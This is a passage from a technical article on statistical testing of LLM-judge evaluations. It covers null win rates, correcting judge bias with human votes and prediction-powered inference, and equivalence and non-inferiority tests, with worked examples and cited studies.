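*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a similar test with human voters, in which the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, was entered in Chatbot Arena twice without the site's knowledge. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so if these are 95% margins, the 17-point gap is 1.1 standard errors. The gap corresponds to an expected win rate of 52.4% on Arena's scale, and it can only be noise because the two copies are the same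 model.

The experiment was meant to show what a developer gains by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Even if two versions are identical, the higher of their scores exceeds the model's true level by 0.56 standard errors on average, or about six points here. Testing the difference between that score and a rival's single score against a null of zero is therefore unfair to the rival, no matter how many unbiased people vote.

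Restyled pairs are the most direct way to measure a style effect, because the evaluator decides what differs. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) took answers to factual questions and added source labels and similar signs of evidence without changing the content. On 200 such pairs, GPT-5.5 picked the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Added length alone did not explain the effect, and source labels influenced the choice more than extra evidence text did.

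The figures near 50% do not mean that those two judges were neutral, because the judges could also answer "tie", which was the correct verdict on every pair. If a tie counts as half a win, the null value for the version with citations is between 51% and 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 86% and 93% for GPT-5.5, depending on how many of the other verdicts were ties.

As with markdown, these values apply in full only if the candidate uses citations and the other model doesn't. Zhao and colleagues point out that source labels are decoration when only the final answer counts, but part of an answer's quality when a reader needs to trace a claim to its source.

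Evaluators can avoid the artificial rewriting by using real answers from both models. People who have not seen the judge's verdicts rate the pairs, and the evaluator keeps the pairs they rate as equal. The judge's win rate on these pairs reflects every habit that distinguishes the two models, including ones nobody thought to list. Yang, Hu and colleagues measured self-preference this way, using ratings from two other models.

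Finding such pairs takes some care. Zhao and colleagues had two people check 200 naturally occurring pairs whose final answers matched, and both called 183 of them equivalent. Usami and colleagues had 51 pairs in which the benchmark accepted both answers, but left them out of their estimates because nobody had independently checked that the answers were equally good. Judges may also declare few ties on such pairs. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, now an old model, called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn Arena queries and was poor at identifying the ones that human voters had tied. Human ties are therefore useful as control pairs, because the judge picks a side on most of them and any consistent lean shows.

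Noise in the ratings can lead the evaluator to set the null too high. If the candidate is better on average, some pairs will look equal only because a rater underestimated the candidate's answer. Suppose the ratings contain as much random error as there is real variation in the quality gap across prompts, and both are roughly normal. In pairs with a rated difference of zero, the candidate then keeps half of its average advantage. With a true advantage of 0.24 on the logit scale, an unbiased judge would prefer the candidate in up to 53% of these "equal" pairs, and the evaluator would mistake the three percentage points above 50% for bias. Averaging several raters reduces the error. An evaluator can also estimate the remaining advantage from a second, separate set of ratings on the same pairs.

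### Adding pairs with a known difference

A judge that always answers "tie" would pass every control described so far, but it could not detect real differences. This matters because evaluators often respond to a failed control by telling the judge to ignore small differences. With stricter instructions, Qwen2.5-32B stopped stating preferences between the reworded answers in the first experiment by Usami and colleagues. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the judge picked the better one 50% of the time, down from 94%, and the additional misses were ties.

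Zhao and colleagues found the same trade-off with citations. Stronger warnings against rewarding citations stopped judges from preferring weaker answers that had them, but also changed some verdicts to ties when the plain answer had a more complete chain of evidence. The judges still picked correct answers over wrong ones at least 93% of the time, so testing them only on obvious errors would have missed this loss of sensitivity.

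Some control pairs should therefore contain a modest difference that the evaluator has established by other means. Kaplan included two speedups that had lowered the model's scores in earlier tests. The judge detected both losses and ranked them correctly, although the losses were about twice as large as predicted. Kaplan attributes the discrepancy to a change in how the model generated text and to the addition of harder problems.

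## What is the right null when the judge disagrees with people?

When the aim is to find out which model people prefer, the right null value is the win rate the judge would give if people were evenly split between the two models. This is 50% only if the judge contradicts people equally often in both directions. If the judge's errors favor the candidate, the null is higher. An evaluator can estimate how much higher by having people vote on a sample of the comparisons.

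### From the judge's errors to the null value

Take the human vote as the truth for now, and leave ties aside. Two numbers then describe the judge:

- q₁ is the probability that the judge picks the candidate when people prefer the candidate.
- q₀ is the probability that the judge picks the reference when people prefer the reference.

The candidate can win a comparison in two ways. Either people prefer it and the judge agrees, or people prefer the reference and the judge gets it wrong. If people prefer the candidate in a share h of comparisons, then

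judge's win rate = q₁h + (1 − q₀)(1 − h)

Setting h to one half gives the null value:

null value = (q₁ + 1 − q₀) / 2

Solving the first equation for h turns the judge's win rate into a human one:

h = (judge's win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The table applies both formulas to the running example, where the judge gives the candidate 56%.

| q₁ | q₀ | Agreement with evenly split people | Null value | Human win rate implied by 56% |
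|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 80% | 60% | 43% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 80% | 40% | 77% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 95% | 50% | 57% |

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the unequal error rates raise the null above the candidate's 56%, so people prefer the reference. With both at 0.8, the null stays at 50%, but the judge's errors shrink the measured difference between the models, so people prefer the candidate more than 56% of the time.

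The judges in the top three rows agree with people equally often and have the same Cohen's kappa (0.6), a common measure that adjusts agreement for chance. Neither figure is enough to determine the null value. Agreement only limits it, because the null can't be further from 50% than the rate at which the judge disagrees with people when they are evenly split between the models. With 80% agreement, the null could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

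### Correcting the win rate

The formula for h is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method from disease screening, where q₁ and q₀ are the sensitivity and specificity of a test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language model judges and adds a confidence interval.

Suppose the evaluator draws another 200 comparisons at random from the same pool, and both people and the judge vote on them. People prefer the candidate in 90, and the judge agrees on 81 of those, so q₁ is 0.9. People prefer the reference in 110, and the judge agrees on 77, so q₀ is 0.7. The estimated null is 60%, and the corrected win rate is 43.3%. Its standard error is

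√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + h²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the judge's win rate in the n = 1,000 comparisons without human votes, and m₁ = 90 and m₀ = 110 are the numbers of human votes for each model. The standard error is 5.4 points. Lee and colleagues' 95% interval, which adjusts each proportion slightly for small samples, runs from 32% to 54%, so the evaluator can't tell which model people prefer. About three-quarters of the variance comes from the 200 human votes, so even an unlimited number of extra judge verdicts would reduce the standard error only to 4.7 points.

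Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes for six early chatbots, each compared with randomly chosen opponents. They used 10% of the votes to estimate q₁ and q₀ for GPT-4.1-mini and checked the corrected win rates against the other 90%. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average, which is too wide to distinguish a six-point lead from a tie.

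The effect on rankings depended on the judge. With Gemini 3 Flash, the raw win rates never ranked all six models in the same order as the human votes, while the corrected ones did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw order matched the human order in 86% of splits, and the correction reduced this to 46% because the estimates of q₁ and q₀ were noisy. When the researchers used 40% of the votes for calibration, the corrected order matched in 75% of splits and the raw order in 61%. If few votes are available for calibration, the correction can therefore make the ranking less accurate than leaving the judge's bias in place.

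An evaluator who has human votes could simply count them. In the example, the 200 votes alone give 45% with a standard error of 3.5 points, which is more precise than the corrected estimate. The correction uses the votes only to estimate the judge's accuracy and ignores how many of them favored the candidate. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is still the better choice. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, both must be above about 0.854 for the correction to be better, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

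Ignoring that count lets us use human votes from an older set of comparisons, even one where the candidate did much better or worse, provided that q₁ and q₀ have not changed.

### Moving the test threshold instead

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same algebra to build a test. Their application is safety certification, where the null hypothesis is that a model's failure rate is at or above some limit. They leave the judge's failure rate uncorrected and move the limit to the value the judge would report there:

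limit for the judge = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true limit

TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of good answers that it flags. In a test of a win rate, "people prefer the candidate" replaces "the answer fails", and the true limit is 50%. TPR becomes q₁, FPR becomes 1 − q₀, and the formula gives (q₁ + 1 − q₀) / 2, the same null value as before.

This null is an estimate, like one from control pairs, so the test has to allow for its error. Feng and colleagues add the uncertainty in both error rates to the sampling noise. For a win rate, the standard error under the null is

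√[null(1 − null)/n + ¼q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + ¼q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀]

In the example, this standard error is 3.1 points, twice what it would be if the 60% were exact. At a one-sided 5% level, the judge's win rate has to be above 65.1% to show that people prefer the candidate, or below 54.9% to show that they prefer the reference. The observed 56% is between these thresholds, so it shows neither. If the evaluator treated 60% as exact, the thresholds would be 62.5% and 57.5%, and 56% would look like good evidence that people prefer the reference.

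The thresholds move further from the null when there are fewer human votes, which controls the false positive rate. Feng and colleagues prove that this rate is at most the chosen level plus an error that shrinks as the samples grow. They call this a finite-sample guarantee, but it relies on a normal approximation, which they say may be inaccurate with extremely small calibration sets. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the false positive rate stayed at or below about 5%.

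The method also requires evaluators to choose the judge using separate data. If they try several judges on the 200 votes and then use the same votes to estimate the chosen judge's error rates, the false positive rate can rise again.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, doesn't need q₁ or q₀. It estimates the judge's average error directly and subtracts it:

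1. The judge compares all the answers. In the example, it gives the candidate 56% of 1,000 comparisons.
2. People and the judge both vote on a random sample. In the 200 extra comparisons, people give the candidate 45% and the judge gives it 57% (81 + 33 = 114 wins).
3. The difference estimates the judge's error, which is 12 points in the candidate's favor.
4. Subtracting this from 56% gives an estimated human win rate of 44%.

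The null value for this estimate is 50%, because the estimate is on the scale of human verdicts. The method also handles ties, since each verdict can count as 0, ½ or 1.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = human win rate in the sample + λ × (judge's win rate in the 1,000 − judge's win rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the four steps above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ uses the value of λ that minimizes the variance, and that value is about 0.5 here. The table compares the methods on the same data.

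| Method | Estimated human win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes only | 45.0% | 3.5 points |
| Correction with q₁ and q₀ | 43.3% | 5.4 points |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 44.0% | 3.5 points |
| PPI++ (λ ≈ 0.5) | 44.5% | 2.9 points |

PPI++ does best because it uses both the human win rate in the sample and the judge's verdicts. Its 95% interval runs from 38.7% to 50.3%, so even this method doesn't quite reject an even split.

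Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the gain:

effective votes = human votes / [1 − ρ²(1 − human votes / total comparisons)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, and the total includes the comparisons that people voted on. In the example ρ² is 0.36, so the 200 votes are equivalent to about 287 votes without the judge. Before collecting any votes, an evaluator can use the same formula to check whether a judge of a given quality would save enough labor.

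PPI requires people to vote on a random sample, because the judge's error on comparisons picked for looking suspicious may differ from its error on the rest. The correction with q₁ and q₀ remains valid when people favor the candidate unusually often in the sample, but PPI does not. Feng and colleagues found that PPI usually had more power than their own test. They still defend estimating the error rates, because the rates show how the judge goes wrong and help evaluators choose a better one.

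### Why high agreement can mean more false positives

Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with people, then run ordinary tests on its raw scores. Arawjo simulated this practice while developing evalstats, an open-source Python package that applies PPI to nine common tests. The simulations generate groups of answers with no real difference in quality, add random noise and systematic bias to the judge's scores, and count how often a test finds a difference anyway.

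On five-point ratings, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on most of the usual measures, a range that researchers call "almost perfect". It returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. On continuous scores, the rate rose steadily with the correlation between judge and people. On pass/fail scores, a higher kappa reduced the rate, but it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. With the PPI correction, the rate averaged 4.7% across 5,420 simulated settings.

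Random noise in the judge's scores lowers its agreement with people but also hides its bias. Suppose two groups of 200 answers are equally good, and the judge adds 0.3 standard deviations to every score in one group. If r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones within each group, the expected z for the difference between the groups is 3r. The false positive rate is then about 15% with r = 0.3, 32% with r = 0.5, and 77% with r = 0.9. The bias is the same in all three cases, but with a less noisy judge it is more likely to produce a significant difference between the groups.

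Correlation takes no account of a constant shift, so it can be perfect while the bias remains. Other measures count the shift as disagreement and can't reach 1 until it disappears, which is why the risk on five-point ratings eventually falls. (A bias that shifts both groups equally does no harm here, because it cancels when the test compares them.)

Arawjo leaves win rates to future work, but the limit on the null value leads to a similar warning. If people prefer each model half the time and a judge agrees with them 97% of the time, the judge's kappa is 0.94, yet its null value can still be 53%. Testing against 50% with 1,000 comparisons would then produce frequent false positives.

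A real example in the same paper used 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Six judges scored the essays, and their average score had "substantial" agreement with trained raters on a labeled sample (kappa = 0.66). The judges' raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The corrected test also found no significant difference (p = 0.31). When Arawjo redrew the labeled sample 300 times, the corrected test rejected the null in 5.0% of draws.

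### The cost of human votes

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition, and a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4. A ρ² of 0.4 makes each human label worth about one and a half, which can be a modest saving. For example, 30 human labels with 300 judge scores are worth about 47 human labels without a judge. A judge with a ρ² below about 0.2 isn't worth using.

Judges of open-ended chat may fall well short of this. Arawjo's test data include 1,293 Chatbot Arena votes, which four judges predicted with a pooled correlation of 0.24. That makes ρ² about 0.06, so with a judge's help, 200 human votes would give at most the precision of 212 votes alone. Lee and colleagues similarly found that no judge beat counting the votes on Chatbot Arena. Both tests used models that are no longer the strongest available, and a better judge may help more. But if two people would often disagree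 about the same pair of answers, no judge can predict a single person's vote very well.

### Error rates that differ between models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (May 2026) shows that estimating q₁ and q₀ once and reusing them for every later comparison can give badly wrong results. Two judges separately graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions. The questions were multiple-choice, so the true accuracies were known, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate.

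| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its 95% intervals excluded zero, so it would have given an evaluator false confidence that Qwen was better. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. With Mistral Large, q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. PPI++ with separate labels picked the right model, but it overstated the lead by about nine or ten points.

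The correction magnifies errors because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1. If this divisor is 0.6, a three-point error in the null value becomes a five-point error in the human win rate. If it is 0.2, the error becomes 15 points.

q₁ and q₀ are specific to each pair of models. A judge that favors long answers has a high q₁ and a low q₀ when the candidate writes more than the reference, and the reverse when it writes less. Pooling votes across many pairs doesn't solve this. If the evaluator randomly chooses which model in each pair to call the candidate, q₁ and q₀ are equal on average, and the estimated null is 50% no matter how biased the judge is. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers. This may make the rates safer to reuse, but each group then needs enough votes of its own.

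### Biases in the human votes

All of these methods treat the human vote as correct. Random mistakes by voters have a limited effect. If voters pick the wrong answer 10% of the time in each direction, a true win rate of 60% looks like 58%, but an even split still looks like 50%.

Systematic biases are more serious, because the correction reproduces them. If voters favor whichever answer comes first, and the candidate always comes first, the corrected win rate will favor the candidate too. Randomizing the order for voters as well as for the judge prevents this. A preference for long or heavily formatted answers is harder to correct, and it needs correcting only if the evaluator wants to measure quality by some standard other than what people prefer. An evaluator who wants to measure factual accuracy, for example, should have fact-checkers label the sample instead of asking people which answer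 they like.

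## How can a test show that two models do not differ?

A test can show that two models differ by less than an amount chosen in advance, called the equivalence margin. It cannot show that they are exactly equal, because any finite set of comparisons is also consistent with a small enough difference. The usual method reverses the hypotheses, so that the null hypothesis is that the models differ by at least the margin. The evaluator claims equivalence only if the data reject this null hypothesis.

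### Why a non-significant result is not enough

An ordinary test can fail to reject a null of no difference because the models are close or because there are too few comparisons to detect a difference. For example, Jansen's result of 53 wins in 100 is consistent both with two equal models and with one model winning 60% of comparisons.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, looked for this problem on two public leaderboards that rank models by accuracy. The Open LLM Leaderboard data covered five small open models on four benchmarks, which makes 40 pairs. The MMLU-Pro data covered the top ten models on 12,032 questions, which makes nine pairs of adjacent models. For each pair, Kotawala calculated how many questions a test would need to detect a gap as large as the observed one with 80% power, and called the ranking unresolved if the benchmark had fewer. Eleven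 of the 40 pairs and four of the nine were unresolved. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, these included all seven pairs with gaps of two percentage points or less, and none of the 23 with gaps above five points.

A gap can be statistically significant and still be unresolved, because it has to be 2.80 standard errors from zero to count as resolved, compared with 1.96 to be significant. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with a p-value of 0.049, but the benchmark had only about half the questions needed to resolve that gap.

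Kotawala points out that an unresolved ranking does not mean that the models are equal. Two of the MMLU-Pro pairs are both labelled unresolved but have very different intervals. The third and fourth models were 0.10 points apart, and Kotawala's figures imply a 90% interval from about 0 to 0.2 points, so their accuracy is nearly the same. The eighth and ninth were 0.86 points apart, with an interval from about 0.1 to 1.6 points, so one may be noticeably better.

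The intervals account for how questions on the same subject tend to favor the same model. This matters most when a gap comes from a few subjects. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, which would take 432 independent questions to detect. When Kotawala accounted for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects, the requirement rose to 13,621, and the number of unresolved pairs rose from four to six. An equivalence test that treats related prompts as independent will declare equivalence too easily.

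### Reversing the null hypothesis

The standard equivalence test is TOST, short for two one-sided tests. Donald Schuirmann described it in 1987 for comparing drug formulations. Let d be the true win rate minus the null value, and let m be the margin. The null hypothesis is that d is either −m or lower, or m or higher. The evaluator tests each half separately:

z₁ = (observed difference + m) / standard error

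z₂ = (observed difference − m) / standard error

At the 5% level, the evaluator rejects a difference of −m or lower if z₁ is above 1.645, and a difference of m or higher if z₂ is below −1.645. The evaluator declares the models equivalent only after rejecting both.

A simpler way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. A false positive here means declaring two models equivalent when they differ by m or more. The false positive rate is still at most 5%, because the true difference can't be both below −m and above m.

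In the running example, the candidate wins 560 of 1,000 comparisons, and the 90% interval is

0.56 ± 1.645 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 1,000)

or 53.4% to 58.6%. The result with a margin of five points depends on the null value.

| Null value | p-value of ordinary test | Range within the margin | 90% interval inside? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00015 | 45% to 55% | No | Different, perhaps by more than the margin |
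| 53% | 0.057 | 48% to 58% | No | Neither different nor equivalent |
| 55% | 0.5 | 50% to 60% | Yes | Equivalent |

People most often misreport the middle row. The ordinary test shows no significant difference from 53%, but the true win rate could still be more than five points above 53%.

The 55% in the last row is a known number. If it is instead an estimate from 1,000 control pairs, the evaluator needs an interval for the difference between two estimated rates:

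0.56 − 0.55 ± 1.645 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000)

This interval runs from −2.7 to +4.7 points, so the candidate still passes, but narrowly. With 200 control pairs, the interval would run from −5.3 to +7.3 points and the candidate would fail. Uncertainty about the null value therefore makes equivalence harder to show, as it should.

A difference can also be both significant and within the margin. If a candidate won 5,200 of 10,000 comparisons, its win rate would be four standard errors above 50%, and the 90% interval would be 51.2% to 52.8%. The judge almost certainly prefers this candidate, but by less than five points.

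Two models can be equivalent in the judge's verdicts and still differ in other ways. Given enough comparisons, almost any two models will pass an equivalence test if the judge always answers "tie", picks at random or has a very strong position bias.

The evaluator can correct for this if the judge's error rates are known. If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time, whichever model they prefer, a five-point shift in human preference moves the judge's win rate by only three points. To show that human preference is within five points of an even split, the evaluator then has to show that the judge's win rate is within three points of it.

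### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose the true difference is zero. TOST passes if the observed difference is closer to zero than m minus 1.645 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the observed difference can land too high 10% of the time and too low another 10%. The normal distribution has 10% of its area above 1.28, so the margin must equal 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors. Without ties, the standard error near 50% is 0.5/√n, which gives

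n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.25 / m² ≈ 2.14 / m²

With a margin of five points, that is about 860 comparisons. With three points, it is about 2,380.

Counting each tie as half a win reduces the number of comparisons required. When the expected win rate is 50%, a tie scores exactly the average, so the variance of each comparison falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − share of ties). The middle column below uses 21% ties, close to the median that Lee found among closely matched models on Chatbot Arena.

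| Margin | No ties | 21% ties | 50% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 860 | 680 | 430 |
| 3 points | 2,380 | 1,880 | 1,190 |
| 2 points | 5,350 | 4,230 | 2,680 |
| 1 point | 21,400 | 16,900 | 10,700 |

Dropping the ties instead would change what the margin means. With 50% ties, a half-win rate of 55% is a win rate of 60% among the comparisons with a winner. The evaluator should therefore fix the rule for ties before choosing the margin. If the judge sees each pair in both orders and split verdicts count as ties, the same table gives the number of prompts.

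These numbers are for the easiest case. If the candidate is really two points better, it is only three points from the five-point margin, and 80% power takes about 1,720 comparisons. If the null is estimated from control pairs, the evaluator needs about 1,710 real pairs and as many control pairs, even when the true difference is zero. With fewer than 271 comparisons and no ties, the test cannot show equivalence within a five-point margin, because the 90% interval would extend past the margin even if the candidate won exactly half.

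### An audit of claims about compressed models

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by storing their weights at lower precision, and often say that the compressed model is as good as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected such claims from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, and found sixteen eligible for the audit. None had a margin declared in advance. Ten described the loss only in words like "negligible". The other six gave a number, but always a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept.

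None of the 16 sources released the question-by-question results behind its claim either, so an outsider could not run the paired test. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and some are probably true. The sample is too small and selective to show how common the problem is.

The audit came with a larger analysis of 1,707 public comparisons between an original model and a compressed one. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of questions that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right was 12%, about five times as much. The median of the ratios calculated for each comparison was lower, at 3.85. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

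This disagreement determines how precise the comparison is. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, behave like ties, and only questions that exactly one model gets right add noise. If correctness alone decides each comparison, the half-win rate is 50% plus half the accuracy difference, so a two-point margin in accuracy corresponds to a one-point margin in the half-win rate.

At a margin of two accuracy points, 121 of the 1,707 comparisons passed TOST and 390 showed a significant difference, including 11 that did both. 1,207 comparisons, or 71%, did neither. In an ordinary test, all of these would count as "no significant difference", although the data don't show that the loss is under two points.

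Singh also gives tables of the number of questions that TOST needs for 80% power when the true difference is zero. They use the formula

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × disagreement rate / m²

The 0.84 is too small because it gives each of the two one-sided tests only an 80% chance of passing. When the true difference is zero, each test fails 20% of the time, and the two never fail together because their failures are on opposite sides, so both pass only about 60% of the time. Neither the main text nor the appendix that derives the formula adjusts for this. Using 1.28 instead raises every requirement by about 39%. For MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, the typical requirement at two points rises from 2,164 questions to about 3,000.

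The correction strengthens the audit's one finding of a possibly undersized evaluation. The paper that introduced GPTQ, a popular compression method, used 1,838 questions. Singh calculated that it needed 2,010 at a typical disagreement rate and 1,364 at a low one, and concluded that whether it had enough depended on the rate. The corrected figures are about 2,780 and 1,890, so the evaluation was too small at either rate. The evaluations behind the other ten claims that Singh could assess are still large enough at the typical rate. Each could detect a difference of one point or less, so it had more than three times the corrected number of questions.

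Certifying equivalence takes about 9% more questions than detecting a difference as large as the margin. Singh warns that detecting the difference takes more, but that conclusion comes from an incorrect formula.

More questions would not remove another source of variation that Singh measured. GPTQ and its rival AWQ both use a small sample of text to decide how to compress a model. Singh compressed four models with each method five times, changing only that sample, and tested them on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the method that scored higher changed from one sample to another. An equivalence test on one pair of compressed models therefore says little about the two methods in general, however many questions it uses. (The same is true of language models that a developer trains more than once.)

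### How wide should the margin be?

The margin should be the smallest difference that would change the decision. A company that saves half its computing costs might accept a candidate that wins 47% of comparisons instead of 50%. A team that wants to publish a claim of "the same quality" should allow a much smaller difference. With a margin of five percentage points, a model could win 55% of comparisons, a lead of about 35 points on Arena's rating scale, and still count as equivalent. A Bayesian analysis requires the same decision, because someone has to set its region of practical equivalence.

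An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the results can nearly always find one wide enough to call the models equivalent. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which pass each piece of text through a few of many small sub-networks. They trained models with five ways of choosing the sub-networks and compared the prediction error, or loss, of all ten pairs. All ten pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.03, but only five were at 0.02. Six of the ten differences were also statistically significant, so the paper's claim that the way of choosing doesn't matter depends on the margin.

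The paper justifies its margin of 0.03 with two comparisons. Retraining one of the models from a different random start changed its loss by 0.013, which is a sensible guide because differences that retraining could produce shouldn't matter. But a standard design that the researchers treat as clearly better had an advantage of only 0.033, and this counts against the margin. If an advantage of 0.033 is clear, it is hard to see why 0.03 should be negligible.

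The widest pair also barely passed, with a 90% interval from −0.030 to −0.017. When the researchers allowed for correlation between neighboring batches of text, one version of the interval reached −0.031, which is outside the margin, though the paper counts the pair as equivalent.

The models had similar loss, but the tests mostly failed to show that their accuracy was similar. On three question-answering benchmarks, only one of nine comparisons passed TOST with a margin of two percentage points. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because the models were so small that they scored close to chance, but a finding of equivalence applies only to the measure tested.

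The margin also affected the result in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), in which 47 people rated how closely models' answers matched expert references. All 28 pairs among eight of the models were equivalent at a margin of five points, but only 24 were equivalent at three points.

A benchmark's own design can supply a margin. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models solve the same kinds of puzzle equally well in English and Korean. They had adjusted the puzzles' difficulty until a reference model's accuracy was within ten points of a target, so they used ten points as the margin. All 12 models that scored above a minimum level passed. A McNemar test, the usual test for paired right-or-wrong results, also found a significant difference for four models on the 900 puzzles per model that were matched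 one to one. The largest difference was 4.8 points. Choi and colleagues describe these differences as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

The first half of that description is a little generous, because they didn't correct the four results for running 12 tests. The second half depends on who is using the result. Ten points is a natural margin for someone designing puzzles, since smaller differences are within the tolerance of the difficulty levels, but it is less natural for a Korean user. Over all the translated puzzles, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean. It would have failed with a five-point margin, and so would Qwen3.5-27B, which had a gap of 4.8 points.

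Readers who disagree with a margin can use the 90% interval to apply their own. The smallest margin at which the result would pass is the distance from the null value to the further end of the interval. For the 560 wins, this is 8.6 points around a null of 50%, 5.6 points around 53% and 3.6 points around 55%. These figures describe the data well, but an evaluator who chooses one of them as the margin after seeing the result has not controlled the false positive rate.

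### When only a loss matters

Someone who replaces a model with a cheaper one seldom minds if the replacement is better, so a non-inferiority test omits the upper of the two one-sided tests in TOST. Its null hypothesis is that the candidate's win rate is at least m below the null value. The candidate passes if the lower end of the 90% interval is above the null value minus m.

The running example fails TOST around 50% only because the candidate may be better by more than the margin. It passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of five points, since the lower end of its interval is 53.4% and the threshold is 45%. It would pass with any known null value below 58.4%. Most of the length and style effects in the earlier examples keep the null below that value, but the judge with unequal error rates puts it at 60%, where the candidate would fail.

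A non-inferiority test can fail in only one way, so 0.84 is the right number in its sample-size formula. If the models are equal and there are no ties, the test needs about 620 comparisons for a margin of five points and 1,720 for a margin of three. Singh's tables are therefore correct for this test, which is arguably the better one for a compressed model.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use an ordinary null hypothesis for the same problem in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They test whether a model has lost accuracy after a change meant to make it faster. They count the questions that only the original gets right and those that only the new version gets right, then compare the two counts with a one-sided sign test. They treat questions on which the models agree as ties. For right-or-wrong results, this is a one-sided version of the exact McNemar test.

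With more than 20,000 questions, the test is sensitive enough to flag a version of Llama-3.3 70B that was only 0.29 points less accurate than the original (p = 0.025). Kübler and colleagues also tried four changes to a smaller Llama model that should make no difference, such as running it again or moving it to another type of chip. Rounding errors still changed the result on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions, but about equally in both directions, and the test flagged none of the four changes.

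A version that the test does not flag may still be slightly worse, as the researchers say themselves. Two more versions of the 70B model show how detection and non-inferiority come apart:

| Version | Accuracy lost | p-value for a loss | Largest plausible loss (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8-dynamic | 0.20 points | 0.063 | 0.41 points |
| w8a8 | 0.61 points | 0.00001 | 0.84 points |

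The first version does not differ significantly from the original on the McNemar test, but it may still be worse. The second is almost certainly worse than the original, yet it would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of one point. A team that has decided it can tolerate a one-point loss should accept both.

### Non-inferiority in chess engines

Chess engine developers routinely use non-inferiority tests. When they want to remove code to simplify the program, they only need to show that the engine does not get much weaker. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* calls this a non-regression test and describes how to run one.

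Fishtest, the testing platform for the Stockfish engine, has the two versions play each opening twice with colors reversed. It treats the pair of games as one observation with five possible results: two losses, a loss and a draw, an even result (two draws, or a win and a loss), a win and a draw, or two wins. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, this saves substantial resources compared with counting wins, draws and losses game by game. Pairing helps here for the same reason it helps with a judge that has a strong position bias. When an opening favors White, two equal engines tend to win one game each, and these results cancel within the pair.

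The developers use a sequential test, which compares two hypotheses after every game and stops when the results clearly favor one, so the number of games isn't fixed in advance. For example, suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a candidate's true win rate is 45%, which would be unacceptable, or 50%. There are no ties, and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction.

1. Start a running total at zero.
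2. For each win, add ln(0.50 / 0.45), or 0.105. For each loss, add ln(0.50 / 0.55), or −0.095.
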